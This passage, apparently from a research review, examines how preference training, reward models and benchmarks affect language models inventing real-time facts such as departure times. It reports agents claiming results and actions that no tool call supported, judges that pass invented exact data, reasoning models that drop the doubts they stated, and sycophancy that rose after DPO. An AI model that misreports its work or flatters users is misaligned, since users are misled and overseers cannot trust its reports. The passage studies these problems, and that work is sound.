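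Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model didn't get fully right. Models can rank very differently on this measure than on accuracy. In the original 2025 results, GPT-5 at its high setting shared the top accuracy of 39% but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Artificial Analysis, the company behind the benchmark, currently lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the leader, with 79% accuracy and a penalised score of 67. These figures imply that it gave wrong answers to about 12% of the questions, more than half of the 21% that it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate. These results concern fixed facts, so they don't show how often any of these models would invent a train time.

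### How many questions a comparison needs

With only 80 real-time questions, a gap between 40% and 25% could easily be missed. The usual approximation for the number of questions per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With p₁ at 0.40 and p₂ at 0.25,

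n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.1875) / 0.0225 ≈ 149

The tester needs about 150 real-time questions per model to detect a difference of 15 percentage points. With 80, the chance of detecting it is only about 54%. If the difference were half as large (40% against 32.5%), the tester would need about 640 questions per model.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but 150 rewordings of the question about Manchester are not. It also assumes that the two models answered separate sets of questions. When both answer the same set, the tester can use McNemar's test, which counts only the questions on which their results differ. Gurram uses it to compare paired runs of the same tasks. If the models tend to invent answers to the same questions, McNemar's test needs fewer questions than the formula gives.

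### Calibration without a stated confidence

Many studies of preference training report calibration instead of fabrication. The standard measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester groups answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. If a model gives 40 departure times, each with a stated confidence of 90%, and two are correct, its accuracy is 5% and its ECE is 85 percentage points.

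*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) explains that expected calibration error (ECE) requires a confidence score and a verdict on correctness for every answer. An answer such as "The next train is at 14:37" comes with no confidence score, and a bare refusal contains no answer to judge. A tester could treat every unhedged answer as 100% confident, but ECE would then equal the error rate.

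Scores could also come from the model's token probabilities, but users don't see these, so someone who reads an unhedged "14:37" gets no warning from them, even if they are perfectly calibrated.

A predictor can also get a low ECE while ignoring the question. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) compared ways of predicting whether a model's answers were right. A baseline that used only the model's overall accuracy on the training questions had an ECE of 0.04 on one question set. A predictor that used the model's internal activity had a worse ECE, 0.12, in the language it was trained on. But it scored a right answer above a wrong one 82% of the time, compared with 50% for the baseline, which is no better than chance.

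Recent model releases include little calibration data to compare. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports they examined for nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Comparing the wording with the model's consistency

Without a confidence score, some researchers measure how certain the wording sounds. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) gives the example of a reply that calls Barack Obama an American politician and then adds, "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure." Only the first claim sounds decisive. A reply is faithful if the decisiveness of each claim matches the model's confidence in it.

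*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) estimates a model's confidence in a claim by sampling many replies to the same question and measuring how often they don't contradict the claim. Another language model rates the claim's decisiveness. The claim's score is 1 minus the gap between confidence and decisiveness.

Suppose the tester asks about the train 20 times. Two replies give 14:37 and the rest give other times, so confidence in 14:37 is 10%, and the claim scores 0.1 if the model states it without a hedge. If 18 of the 20 replies agree on a 15-minute interval, that claim scores 0.9 when stated without a hedge. A reply that makes both claims averages 0.5, which doesn't show that one was well founded and the other was a guess.

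Averages across questions have a similar problem, because a model that is usually confident can score well by always sounding sure. Researchers therefore average the scores within each level of confidence, and then across levels. The resulting measure is called cMFG, and a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence scores 0.5 on it. The best current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, according to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026).

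This method can detect a guess worded as fact, but it misses errors that the model repeats consistently, such as OLMo 2 giving the year as 2023. Deferrals can also inflate the measured confidence. If 18 of the 20 replies referred the user to the departure board and two gave 14:37, no reply would contradict 14:37, and the model's confidence in it could be measured as 100%. The tester has to decide in advance how to count deferrals.

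### Trading detail for accuracy

A model can also lower its risk of error by giving a vaguer answer. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, split long replies into claims and replace the doubtful ones with less specific versions. They measure the result with two quantities:

risk = 1 − (supported claims / all claims)

coverage = information in the new reply / information in the original reply

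Replacing "the 14:37 from platform 12" with "a train this afternoon" lowers both risk and coverage. Coverage can mislead when details are invented, because it counts the information in the original reply's false claims. Removing an invented platform number therefore lowers coverage, although the user loses nothing of value.

Changing the precision of answers can greatly affect their accuracy. When Ellinger and Groh shortened the dates given by one small model, Ministral 3 3B, to just the year, accuracy rose from 38.36% to 74.53%. The model often knew the year but had added a wrong day or month.

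Their work also shows how a scoring rule can reward vague answers. In one comparison, they ranked correct answers above abstentions and abstentions above errors, and used precision only to choose between two correct answers. Under this rule, generic replies such as "an author" won more often than they lost against every model, trained or untrained. A rule like this would favour "some time today" over any departure time that might be wrong.

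Other scoring methods err in the opposite direction. Goren and colleagues note that several earlier studies told human annotators, and in some cases AI judges, to prefer specific answers. Such ratings would favour an exact time like 14:37 over a general pattern, regardless of the raters' own preferences.

### Guesses with a disclaimer

AbstentionBench can count an invented time as an abstention if it comes with a disclaimer. FreshQA is much stricter and gives credit only for a confident, definite answer or one that is obvious from the reply. It generally rejects approximate numbers. Under its strict grading, an answer with a warning about the knowledge cutoff gets credit only if the fact clearly hasn't changed.

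FreshQA marks a wrong guess as incorrect even if it comes with a disclaimer, but it also gives no credit for an honest deferral. In the 2023 tests, GPT-4 got no credit for the 60% of fast-changing questions it refused to answer, and ChatGPT got none for the 16% it refused.

The published rules of three benchmarks would probably treat the same replies as follows, assuming that the model has no live data and that 14:37 is wrong:

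| Benchmark | "The next train is at 14:37." | "Around 14:37, but my information may be out of date." | "I can't see live departures. Check the station's board." |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA (Vu and colleagues) | No credit | No credit | No credit |
| AA-Omniscience (Jackson and colleagues) | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| MCP-AgentBench (Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MCP-AgentBench*) | Pass | Pass | Fail |

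### Exact data as proof of a lookup

MCP-AgentBench tests agents on 600 tasks that require outside tools. OpenAI's o3-mini judges whether each final answer passes. Under the judge's instructions, specific outside data counts as proof that the agent used a tool. In the instructions' example about the time, "3:12 AM" is sufficient evidence by itself, and the judge must not fail an answer for lacking proof of where the data came from. An answer that uses vague wording such as "typically" without concrete details counts as general knowledge and fails.

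The judge sees the user's question, a reference answer and the agent's final answer, but no tool logs. Guo and colleagues list answers that contradict tool outputs among the errors they found, which suggests that someone compared some answers with the logs, but the pass rate doesn't depend on that comparison. The reference answer helps little with real-time questions because it records what was correct when the annotators wrote it. Under its instructions, the judge must also accept different values and may reject data only if it is obviously impossible.

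This design is sensible because an agent can solve a task in several ways, and a short correct answer shouldn't fail for not describing the lookup. If an agent nearly always calls its tools, an exact time in its answer probably came from one of them. The judge also matched the majority verdict of three human experts on 91.67% of 60 answers. But if the experts couldn't see the logs either, they could have accepted the same invented times.

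Gurram's experiments show how large this error can be. He gave agents simulated tools for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping, and wrote a program that checks the logs for the right calls and compares the values in the answer with what the tools returned. A simple text-matching grader passed Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, on 63.4% of 306 tasks, while the log check passed it on 5.6%. In 51% of the runs, the model's answer included results or claims of completed actions that no tool call supported. People missed such cases too. In eight of the 18 disagreements between the program and a panel of three annotators, the annotators had accepted a plausible result that the agent described without running any tool.

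Much of this came from the software around the model, which let a model write a tool call and a final answer in the same output, then ended the task before the call could run. Another model, Qwen2.5-14B, called tools in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with its standard tool interface. A fabrication rate measured with tools enabled therefore depends on both the model and the software.

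A tester can check a judge like MCP-AgentBench's by giving it replies from the tools-off run. Any exact departure time in those replies has no live source, so the judge makes a mistake whenever it passes a reply that contains one. This check is especially important if developers plan to train on the judge's verdicts, because each mistaken pass would reward the model for inventing a time.

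## Evidence from human ratings and reward models

The effect of preference training depends on whether raters and reward models score an invented departure time above an answer that refers the user to the departure board. DeVilling had only examples to support the claim that raters mark down uncertainty, but other researchers have searched preference data and tested reward models to see how hedges, stated confidence and refusals affect scores. They used trivia, exam questions and writing tasks, so their results are only indirect evidence about train times.

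### Hedges in preference data

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (*Relying on the Unreliable*, 2024) examined four public datasets used to train a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. Each record pairs a chosen text with a rejected one. The researchers searched the texts for hedges, such as "I'm not sure", and certainty markers, such as "I'm confident".

| Wording | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
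|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Certainty marker | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Certainty markers and hedges were both slightly more common in the rejected texts, so raters did not particularly favor expressions of certainty. In direct comparisons, they chose plain text 9% more often than text with a certainty marker. They chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than text with a certainty marker.

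These effects are small. The shares in the table imply that when only one text in a pair contained a hedge, raters chose it roughly 47% of the time. Preference training can magnify a gap like that. With β at 0.1, the odds formula from the theory section would cut the odds of a hedge to about a third of their earlier value. But the counts don't control for other differences between the texts. People and models tend to hedge when they are unsure, which is also when they are more often wrong, so some raters may have rejected the error rather than the hedge.

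To isolate the effect of wording, Zhou and colleagues gave the OpenAssistant reward model questions about capital cities, with replies that consisted only of opening words such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, certainty markers 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Under the standard formula linking scores to choices, a rater with those scores would pick a plain opening over a hedged one 99.7% of the time, far more lopsided than the choices in the datasets. Training may have exaggerated a slight tendency in those choices. The scores may also be unreliable here, since the replies broke off before giving an answer and such replies were probably rare in the reward model's training data.

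Zhou and colleagues also compared language models from before and after preference training, using versions available in 2023. They gave multiple-choice exam questions to three models in the GPT-3 family: a base model, one with SFT and one with RLHF. Most of the prompts asked for an expression of certainty. The base and SFT models produced more hedges than certainty markers, and the RLHF model did the opposite. Llama 2 showed the same reversal, but its chat version had gone through both SFT and RLHF, so that comparison can't separate their effects.

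The reversal seems to conflict with the rating data, where certainty markers did no better than plain text. The prompts may explain the difference. Requiring a marker rules out a plain statement and leaves only certainty markers and hedges, and the OpenAssistant reward model scored certainty markers well above hedges. OpenAI's own reward model may have behaved differently.

### What users do with a hedge

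The same study tested how people act on these phrases. Twenty-five people in the United States each saw 106 hard questions about capital cities, with the first words of an imaginary assistant's reply to each. They decided whether to rely on the assistant or look the answer up later. They relied on it 89% of the time when the opening expressed certainty, 86% when it was plain and 10% when it contained a hedge.

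So people took answers without a hedge to be confident. A passenger would presumably trust "The next train is at 14:37" about as much as "I'm certain the next train is at 14:37".

The choice of hedge made a large difference:

| Opening words | Participants who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
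| "It's most likely it's" | 84% |

A benchmark might count "It's most likely the 14:37" as a hedged guess, but on these figures it would hardly slow a passenger down.

In a second set of experiments, new participants saw complete answers over 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had chosen well. Relying on a correct answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking up the answer scored zero. One group saw five confident wrong answers among the first 20 questions. After that, Marvin's wording always indicated whether its answer was correct, but the group made the right choice only 86% of the time. Another group, which had seen five correct answers with needless hedges, reached 98%, so confident errors impaired later choices more than excessive caution did.

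This experiment measured participants' reliance on answers and didn't ask which wording they preferred. A person might enjoy a confident answer but be better served by a cautious one. The scoring also undervalues looking things up. Giving that choice a zero makes sense in a trivia game, but a passenger who checks the departure board gets the correct time.

### Direct and hedged answers in newer reward models

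*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) retested the OpenAssistant model, which is now old, alongside four newer reward models, three from the Skywork series and one from the Allen Institute for AI. One of the Skywork models led RewardBench2, a public ranking of reward models, at the time.

They built pairs of replies that differed only in the opening. One read "The answer is" followed by an answer, and the other put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the same words. The answers came from four sets of questions covering general knowledge, reasoning, school mathematics and exam subjects. Fein and colleagues also set out how a good reward model should rank the four possible replies:

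direct and right ≥ hedged and right ≥ hedged and wrong ≥ direct and wrong

By this standard, a wrong departure time stated as fact belongs at the very bottom.

The reward models mostly reversed the last two places, scoring a wrong answer lower when it was hedged. On the MMLU exam questions, the top-ranked Skywork model scored the hedged wrong answer above the same answer without the hedge only 2.4% of the time. The one exception was the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA's general-knowledge questions, where it scored the hedged wrong answer higher 63% of the time.

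A hedge could even make the models pick a wrong answer over a right one. When Fein and colleagues hedged the right answer and left the wrong one direct, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On MMLU, the top-ranked model then picked the right answer 46% of the time.

The top-ranked reward model's preference for directness barely weakened on questions where it had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. It preferred the direct version of the right answer 99.7% of the time on MMLU questions that it judged correctly, and 98.6% of the time on those it got wrong. The preference would be reasonable if it weakened when the model was less reliable. That it barely did is a bad sign for real-time questions, where a reward model has no way to recognize the right answer.

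### Removing the penalty

The correction is surprisingly simple. A reward model converts each reply into a long list of numbers, its activation h, and computes the score from that. Fein and colleagues averaged the activations for hedged replies and for direct ones, took the difference and scaled it to length one. This gives a direction p that roughly represents hedging. They then removed that component from each new reply before computing its score:

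corrected activation = h − α(p·h)p

Setting α to 1 removes the whole component. The method needs no retraining, and 500 examples were enough to find the direction for most of the question sets.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the right answer has a hedge, before → after (points) | Hedged error beats direct error on MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 9.4 → −3.6 | 38% → 49% |
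| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 → −1.5 | 3% → 83% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 → 1.8 | 6% → 70% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 → 0.5 | 28% → 80% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B (top-ranked) | 27.1 → 0.8 | 2% → 47% |

The OpenAssistant model started with the smallest penalty, so newer reward models are not always better in this respect. But it was also by far the least accurate of the five, so its accuracy had less room to fall.

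After the correction, the models' preferences depended more on whether they could judge the question. On MMLU, the top-ranked model preferred the direct version of the right answer 65% of the time when it had judged the question correctly and 34% of the time when it hadn't. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 stayed at 70.1%, so the correction did little harm to the models' general judgement.

Fein and colleagues didn't train a chatbot on the corrected scores, so the effect on its answers is unknown. The correction removes a penalty for hedging but doesn't reward naming a live source. It would also raise the score of an answer like "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the next train is at 14:37", even though the time is invented.

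### Confidence as a number

Some of the earliest evidence that reward models favour confident replies came from *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024). Leng, Huang and colleagues took chosen and rejected replies from the original RewardBench and added a random confidence score to each, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). Given two copies of the same reply, the reward models consistently favoured the one with the higher score, even when raters had rejected the reply. On this evidence, they would prefer "14:37. Confidence: 9" to "14:37. Confidence: 2", although the confidence score is no evidence of the train's time. The bias was weaker but still present when no instruction asked for a confidence score.

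A biased reward model doesn't always produce a badly calibrated chatbot. Leng and colleagues trained Llama3-8B with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, and tested it on six question sets. In their results for short answers, calibration error was lower after ordinary PPO than in the SFT model on four of the six sets, although they conclude that ordinary PPO made calibration worse.

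The training prompts probably account for this. In the ordinary runs, no prompt asked for a confidence score, so the reward model's bias toward high scores had little chance to affect training. In another run, Leng and colleagues added that request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts and kept the same reward model. Calibration then became worse than the SFT model's on five of the six sets. A bias in the reward model matters most when the training questions trigger it, so a developer who never trains on questions about live departures may never see how the reward model scores answers to them.

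Fein and colleagues repeated the test with the labels "low", "medium" and "high". The label that the top-ranked Skywork model scored highest had a correlation of 0.35 with whether the answer was right, so the model's higher scores for confidence weren't purely bias. Completely removing the confidence directions cut the correlation to 0.13 for this model but raised it from 0.18 to 0.39 for another Skywork model, so this kind of correction needs tuning for each reward model.

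### Detail that raters don't check

Reward models learn from the choices of human raters, who have limited time. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to give replies an overall score from 1 to 5 and a different group to mark errors in them. The tasks were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to questions. Of the ten error types, refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

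This may be because factual errors take more work to find than refusals. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, crowdworkers' agreement was 0.94 for refusals but only 0.64 for factual errors.

In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write in a cautious or an assertive tone. The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and Hosking and colleagues checked a smaller sample themselves. Leaving out refusals, the two groups found factual errors at very different rates:

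| Tone of the reply | Errors found by crowdworkers | Errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers noticed the fewest errors in the assertive replies, even though those replies contained the most. This may be partly because they worked quickly. They earned £0.60 for each pair of replies and typically more than £13 an hour, which works out at less than three minutes to read two texts and check both for seven kinds of error.

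Real-time questions make checking harder still, because a rater may see the reply days later, when the departure board shows other trains.

Replies that sounded more assertive also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues note that assertiveness may raise the scores, or good replies may simply sound more assertive.

All of this evidence concerns tone, and giving an exact minute is a different cue from sounding assertive. The closest evidence on precision is still Yaniv and Foster's finding that most people preferred a narrow, wrong range to a wide, correct one. Their choices didn't include a deferral.

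Reward models don't always score detailed replies higher, though. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested them on replies altered to be, for example, longer, vaguer or more flattering. The models tended to score the altered versions higher, and their preferences differed from people's when replies were vague. A reward model might therefore rate "Trains run regularly throughout the day" higher than a passenger would.

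Length also has mixed effects. In a test by Fein and colleagues, reward models chose between right and wrong solutions to school math problems. When the right solution was long-winded, the AllenAI model's accuracy fell from 81% to 56%, while the OpenAssistant model's rose from 50% to 84%. The developers of the newer models had tried to train out a bias toward long answers and seem to have overcorrected.

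### Ratings that reward honesty

Developers can change what raters look for. In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, the crowdworkers who marked errors also gave overall scores, which matched the errors more closely than scores from people who hadn't seen the list of error types. Asking raters "Could the model have known this?" might have a similar effect on how they rate answers about train times.

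Their list of errors already came close to that question. It included offers by a chatbot to do something it couldn't, such as access the internet. It also included refusals, but only of reasonable requests, and the instructions allowed a model to refuse an impossible one. Under these rules, "I can't see live departures" is an acceptable reply from a model without tools. But false offers were too rare in the experiment to show how much they affect scores. The people who gave only overall scores, the kind of rating usually used in preference training, had not seen the rules and judged by whatever criteria they thought important.

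A developer can also build the penalty for confident errors into training. Leng and colleagues tried two methods. The first retrains the reward model on copies of each reply with high and low confidence scores, using the loss

−log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

Here r is the reward and σ converts a difference in scores into a probability of being preferred. The loss falls as the reward model gives higher scores to high confidence on chosen replies and to low confidence on rejected ones. Llama3-8B trained with this reward model had lower calibration error than the ordinary PPO version on all six question sets. On science questions, for example, the error fell from 6.8 to 2.7 percentage points.

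The second method leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training:

adjusted reward = r + w × (r − running average) × (s − 0.5)

The confidence s runs from 0 to 1, r is the score for the reply without its confidence statement, and w sets the strength of the adjustment. With w at 2, a reply that scores one point below average loses a further 0.8 if its stated confidence is 90% and gains 0.8 if it is 10%. Raising w from 0.5 to 2 reduced calibration error on every question set but slightly lowered general chat quality, from 8.03 to 7.87 on the MT-Bench benchmark.

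Neither method checks whether an answer is true. The first relies on the rater's choice and the second on the reward model's score. If raters prefer an answer of 14:37 to one that refers the user to the board, the first method will train the reward model to favour 14:37 with high confidence, and the second will add a bonus for it. DeVilling proposes a more direct remedy, training raters to penalize claims the model had no basis for. Zhou and colleagues also suggest training raters to notice their bias against uncertainty, and warn that simply swapping labels in existing datasets could introduce new biases.

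### From a hedge to a deferral

The ranking by Fein and colleagues sorts replies by whether their answer is right, so it can place a hedged trivia answer but not a deferral, which gives no answer. A rater might see a deferral as a refusal, the error that lowered scores most in the ratings Hosking and colleagues collected, or as the most useful reply available.

One of their examples shows why ratings on other questions can't establish whether preference training reduces invented details in answers to real-time questions. Asked how to make sloe gin, a model instructed to sound unsure replied that it didn't know much about it and suggested a recipe website or a friend. Without those instructions, the same model wrote out a recipe. A rater would have good reason to mark down the first answer, because the model could have helped. But when a user asks about the next train to Manchester, a model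 without live data can't do better than say it doesn't know and suggest where to check.

A direct test would show raters three replies to the same real-time question: an invented time, a bare refusal, and the usual interval between departures with a suggestion to check the departure board. Showing some raters a saved copy of the board would test whether knowing the true time changes their choice. Each pair of replies would need nearly 800 independent comparisons to give an 80% chance of distinguishing a 55–45 preference from an even split.

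## Released models compared before and after preference training

Some developers publish a checkpoint after each stage of training, so anyone can see what preference training changed by putting the same questions to a model just before and just after that stage. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists several such series, including OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and Zephyr. Most start with a base model, which has had only pretraining, and continue through SFT and DPO to RLVR.

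If a model invented departure times more often after DPO than before it, something in that stage must have caused the change, but the comparison wouldn't show whether it was the method or the training examples. Most published comparisons count abstentions or measure calibration, so they provide little direct evidence about invented details.

### What AbstentionBench counts

*AbstentionBench* combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright. The questions fall into six groups: those with no known answer, false premises, matters of opinion, missing context, unclear intent, and "stale" questions about events after the model's training data end. The stale group is the closest to real-time questions. One stale question asks for the current audience score of a television series on Rotten Tomatoes. Qwen 2.5 32B deferred, saying that it had no live access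 and sending the user to the show's page on the site. OLMo 7B named "President Hillary Clinton" when asked which president had most recently lost a re-election bid.

The main measure is abstention recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, judges each reply. The judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time, but the researchers tested it on only 150 of the 300 replies they labelled, so the margin of error is about five points either way. The labelled replies came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, so the judge may do worse on the rougher output of a base model.

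A reply that invents an exact time, such as 14:37, but adds a disclaimer can be counted as an abstention, which raises recall. The judge also sees a reference label for whether the model should abstain, with a warning that the label may be wrong. If the judge relies on this label, it will count borderline replies as abstentions only when the model should abstain, which also raises recall. The scores are a rough guide to caution and don't measure how often a model invents exact details.

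### Tülu 3 from stage to stage

Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. These are its average scores at two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion weights:

| Stage | Abstention recall, 8B | Abstention recall, 70B | Accuracy on answerable questions, 8B | Accuracy on answerable questions, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| SFT | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| DPO | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
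| RLVR | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Recall rose by ten points with DPO at both sizes. Accuracy on the answerable questions also rose by nine points, so the models didn't become more cautious just by refusing everything. This is evidence against the idea that preference training always teaches models to make up answers.

DPO had a modest effect, though, multiplying the odds of abstaining by about 1.5 at both model sizes. In the theory section's example, a reward gap of only 0.2 multiplied the odds of deferral by 7.4.

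Recall fell by one or two points after RLVR. The researchers suspect that rewarding clear-cut correct answers makes a model worse at handling questions that don't have one. This fits the argument about right-or-wrong grading, but such a small drop is weak support for it.

The averages also hide differences between groups of questions. Recall improved on most groups, but during SFT it fell sharply on questions with missing context, such as a maths problem without a necessary figure. The researchers suggest that the training data contained too few such examples.

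Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct models start from the same base models as Tülu 3 and also went through SFT and DPO, in several rounds. At 70B, the Instruct model's recall is 0.64, close to Tülu 3's 0.66. At 8B, the Instruct model's recall is 0.66 and Tülu 3's is 0.51, a 15-point gap despite the same base model and the same kinds of training.

### The stale questions

The researchers call performance on the stale questions saturated, meaning that there is little room for improvement. They say this alongside the scores of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has a recall of 0.95 on these questions. However, the same model scored only 0.74 on a reduced version of the benchmark with 100 questions per dataset, so there may be more room for improvement than they suggest.

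Tülu 3's post-training lowered precision on the stale questions, so a larger share of its abstentions counted as needless. The labeling may partly explain this. For the questions from FreshQA, the researchers compared the answers listed on 28 October 2024 with those listed on 18 December 2024. The model was supposed to abstain if the answer had changed and to answer if it hadn't.

Suppose a question asks who currently manages a football club, and the manager kept the job through those seven weeks. A model that replies "I can't check current appointments" loses precision, although its training data couldn't show that nothing had changed. The comparison also misses earlier changes. If the club had replaced its manager in June 2024, training data up to December 2023 would contain only the old name, and the benchmark would still treat the question as answerable.

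Some of the lost precision may therefore be sensible behaviour. The problem doesn't arise with a question about the next train to Manchester, because a model without live data is always right to abstain.

### Each stage adds data as well as a method

The step from SFT to DPO changes both the training method and the examples that the model sees. One of *AbstentionBench*'s sources is CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model shouldn't simply comply with, including questions that need current information. Tülu 3's developers used CoCoNot's training examples in post-training, so some of Tülu 3's improvement on *AbstentionBench* may come from practice on similar questions.

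*AbstentionBench* doesn't report who or what judged Tülu 3's preference pairs, or how many of those pairs compared an admission of ignorance with a guess. Its results therefore can't show whether the ten-point rise came from a preference for such admissions or from something else in the data.

OLMo 3's DPO stage used about 260,000 pairs of replies, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in 125,000 of them, the chosen reply came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B. Nobody compared these replies; the larger model's was assumed to be better. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs.

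For pairs that nobody compared, the effect on real-time questions depends on how the large model answers them. In the Manchester example, if the large model refers the user to the departure board and the small one invents a time, the pair rewards deferral. If both invent a time, the pair rewards the large model's invention, perhaps because it is more fluent.

The choice of pairs can also change a model's behaviour in unintended ways. In the same study, OLMo 3 agreed with users' mistaken or biased views more than twice as often after DPO. DPO on only the GPT-judged pairs led to less of this sycophantic agreement than DPO on only the large-model-against-small-model pairs. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) similarly traced several unintended behaviours in Tülu 3 to accidental patterns in its training data.

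Each training stage also inherits the effects of earlier ones, and a public series of checkpoints shows only one sequence of stages. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) points out that a single sequence isn't enough to separate a stage's own effect from inherited ones. It compares models trained along five different paths, for example with DPO before reinforcement learning and after it. The paper studies values, but the same design would suit abstention.

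### The drop after reasoning training

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. *AbstentionBench* compares two of them with the ordinary models they started from. Recall fell from 0.66 for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to 0.46 for DeepSeek R1 Distill, and from 0.71 for Qwen 2.5 32B to 0.43 for s1.1, an average drop of 24 points. Recall also fell in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training focuses on.

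The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. One question asked how fast a ladder was sliding down a wall, but the researchers had removed the ladder's length. s1.1 stated several times in its reasoning that the length was missing and tried various lengths, but then chose one of the four options without any warning. Allowing s1.1 to reason for longer raised its accuracy but left its abstention recall the same or lower.

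Part of the drop may come from the test itself. The researchers limited the reasoning to 4,000 tokens and then made the model answer, in s1.1's case by inserting the words "Final Answer:". Those words presumably make a model less likely to respond that the question can't be answered. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model tested without this intervention, had a recall of 0.66, about the same as the better ordinary models.

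This result also isn't evidence against preference training. DeepSeek R1 Distill, for example, learned to reason by imitating the output of a larger model.

### Calibration before and after

The best-known comparison of a model before and after post-training is older and concerns calibration. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 plotted the model's confidence against its accuracy, where a perfectly calibrated model would follow the diagonal. The curve was close to the diagonal before post-training and further from it afterwards. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe this report as an exception, since later releases didn't continue the practice.

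Outside researchers can measure open models themselves. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested four series: OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. He measured each checkpoint's overconfidence as the average probability it assigned to its chosen option on 500 multiple-choice questions, minus its accuracy. He also gave the checkpoints 1,000 trivia questions with an instruction to abstain if the chance of being right was below 75%.

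| Model | Overconfidence in points: SFT → preference training → final | Abstention on trivia: SFT → preference training → final |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 18 → 26 → 27 | 48% → 70% → 70% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 19 → 25 → 27 | 5% → 6% → 5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 10 → 24 → 27 | 3% → 3% → 5% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 16 → 25 → 23 | 7% → 12% → 10% |

Overconfidence rose after preference training in all four series, by nine points on average, while accuracy hardly changed. The models mostly gave the same answers, but with higher probabilities.

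A simple correction can undo most of this. A model computes a score z for each option and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(option i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

The temperature, T, is normally 1. If two options have probabilities of 69% and 31%, raising T to 2 brings them back to 60% and 40% without changing which option is more likely. When Moon fitted one temperature to each checkpoint, the difference in calibration error before and after preference training nearly disappeared, ranging from −1.5 to +0.6 points. Preference training had also barely changed the models' ability to give right answers higher probabilities than wrong ones.

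In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in answers that Tülu 3 8B wrote out in full. They asked 22,267 factual questions and selected the answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%.

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4% |
| SFT | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8% |
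| DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 12% |
| RLVR | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13% |

The base model was well calibrated at this level, with about 96% of its confident answers right. That share fell at every later stage, starting with SFT, so preference training accounts for only part of the decline. The direction of the trend is more reliable than the exact figures, because the paper's tables give three different counts of confident errors (23, 38 and 63) for the same Llama base model.

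Answer length can distort this measure. In the Zephyr series, confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT and then rose to 655 after DPO. The SFT model had started to answer in full sentences, and ordinary words such as "the" and "official" lowered the average probability. When Huang and colleagues reduced the threshold to 80%, the SFT model made slightly more confident errors than the base model.

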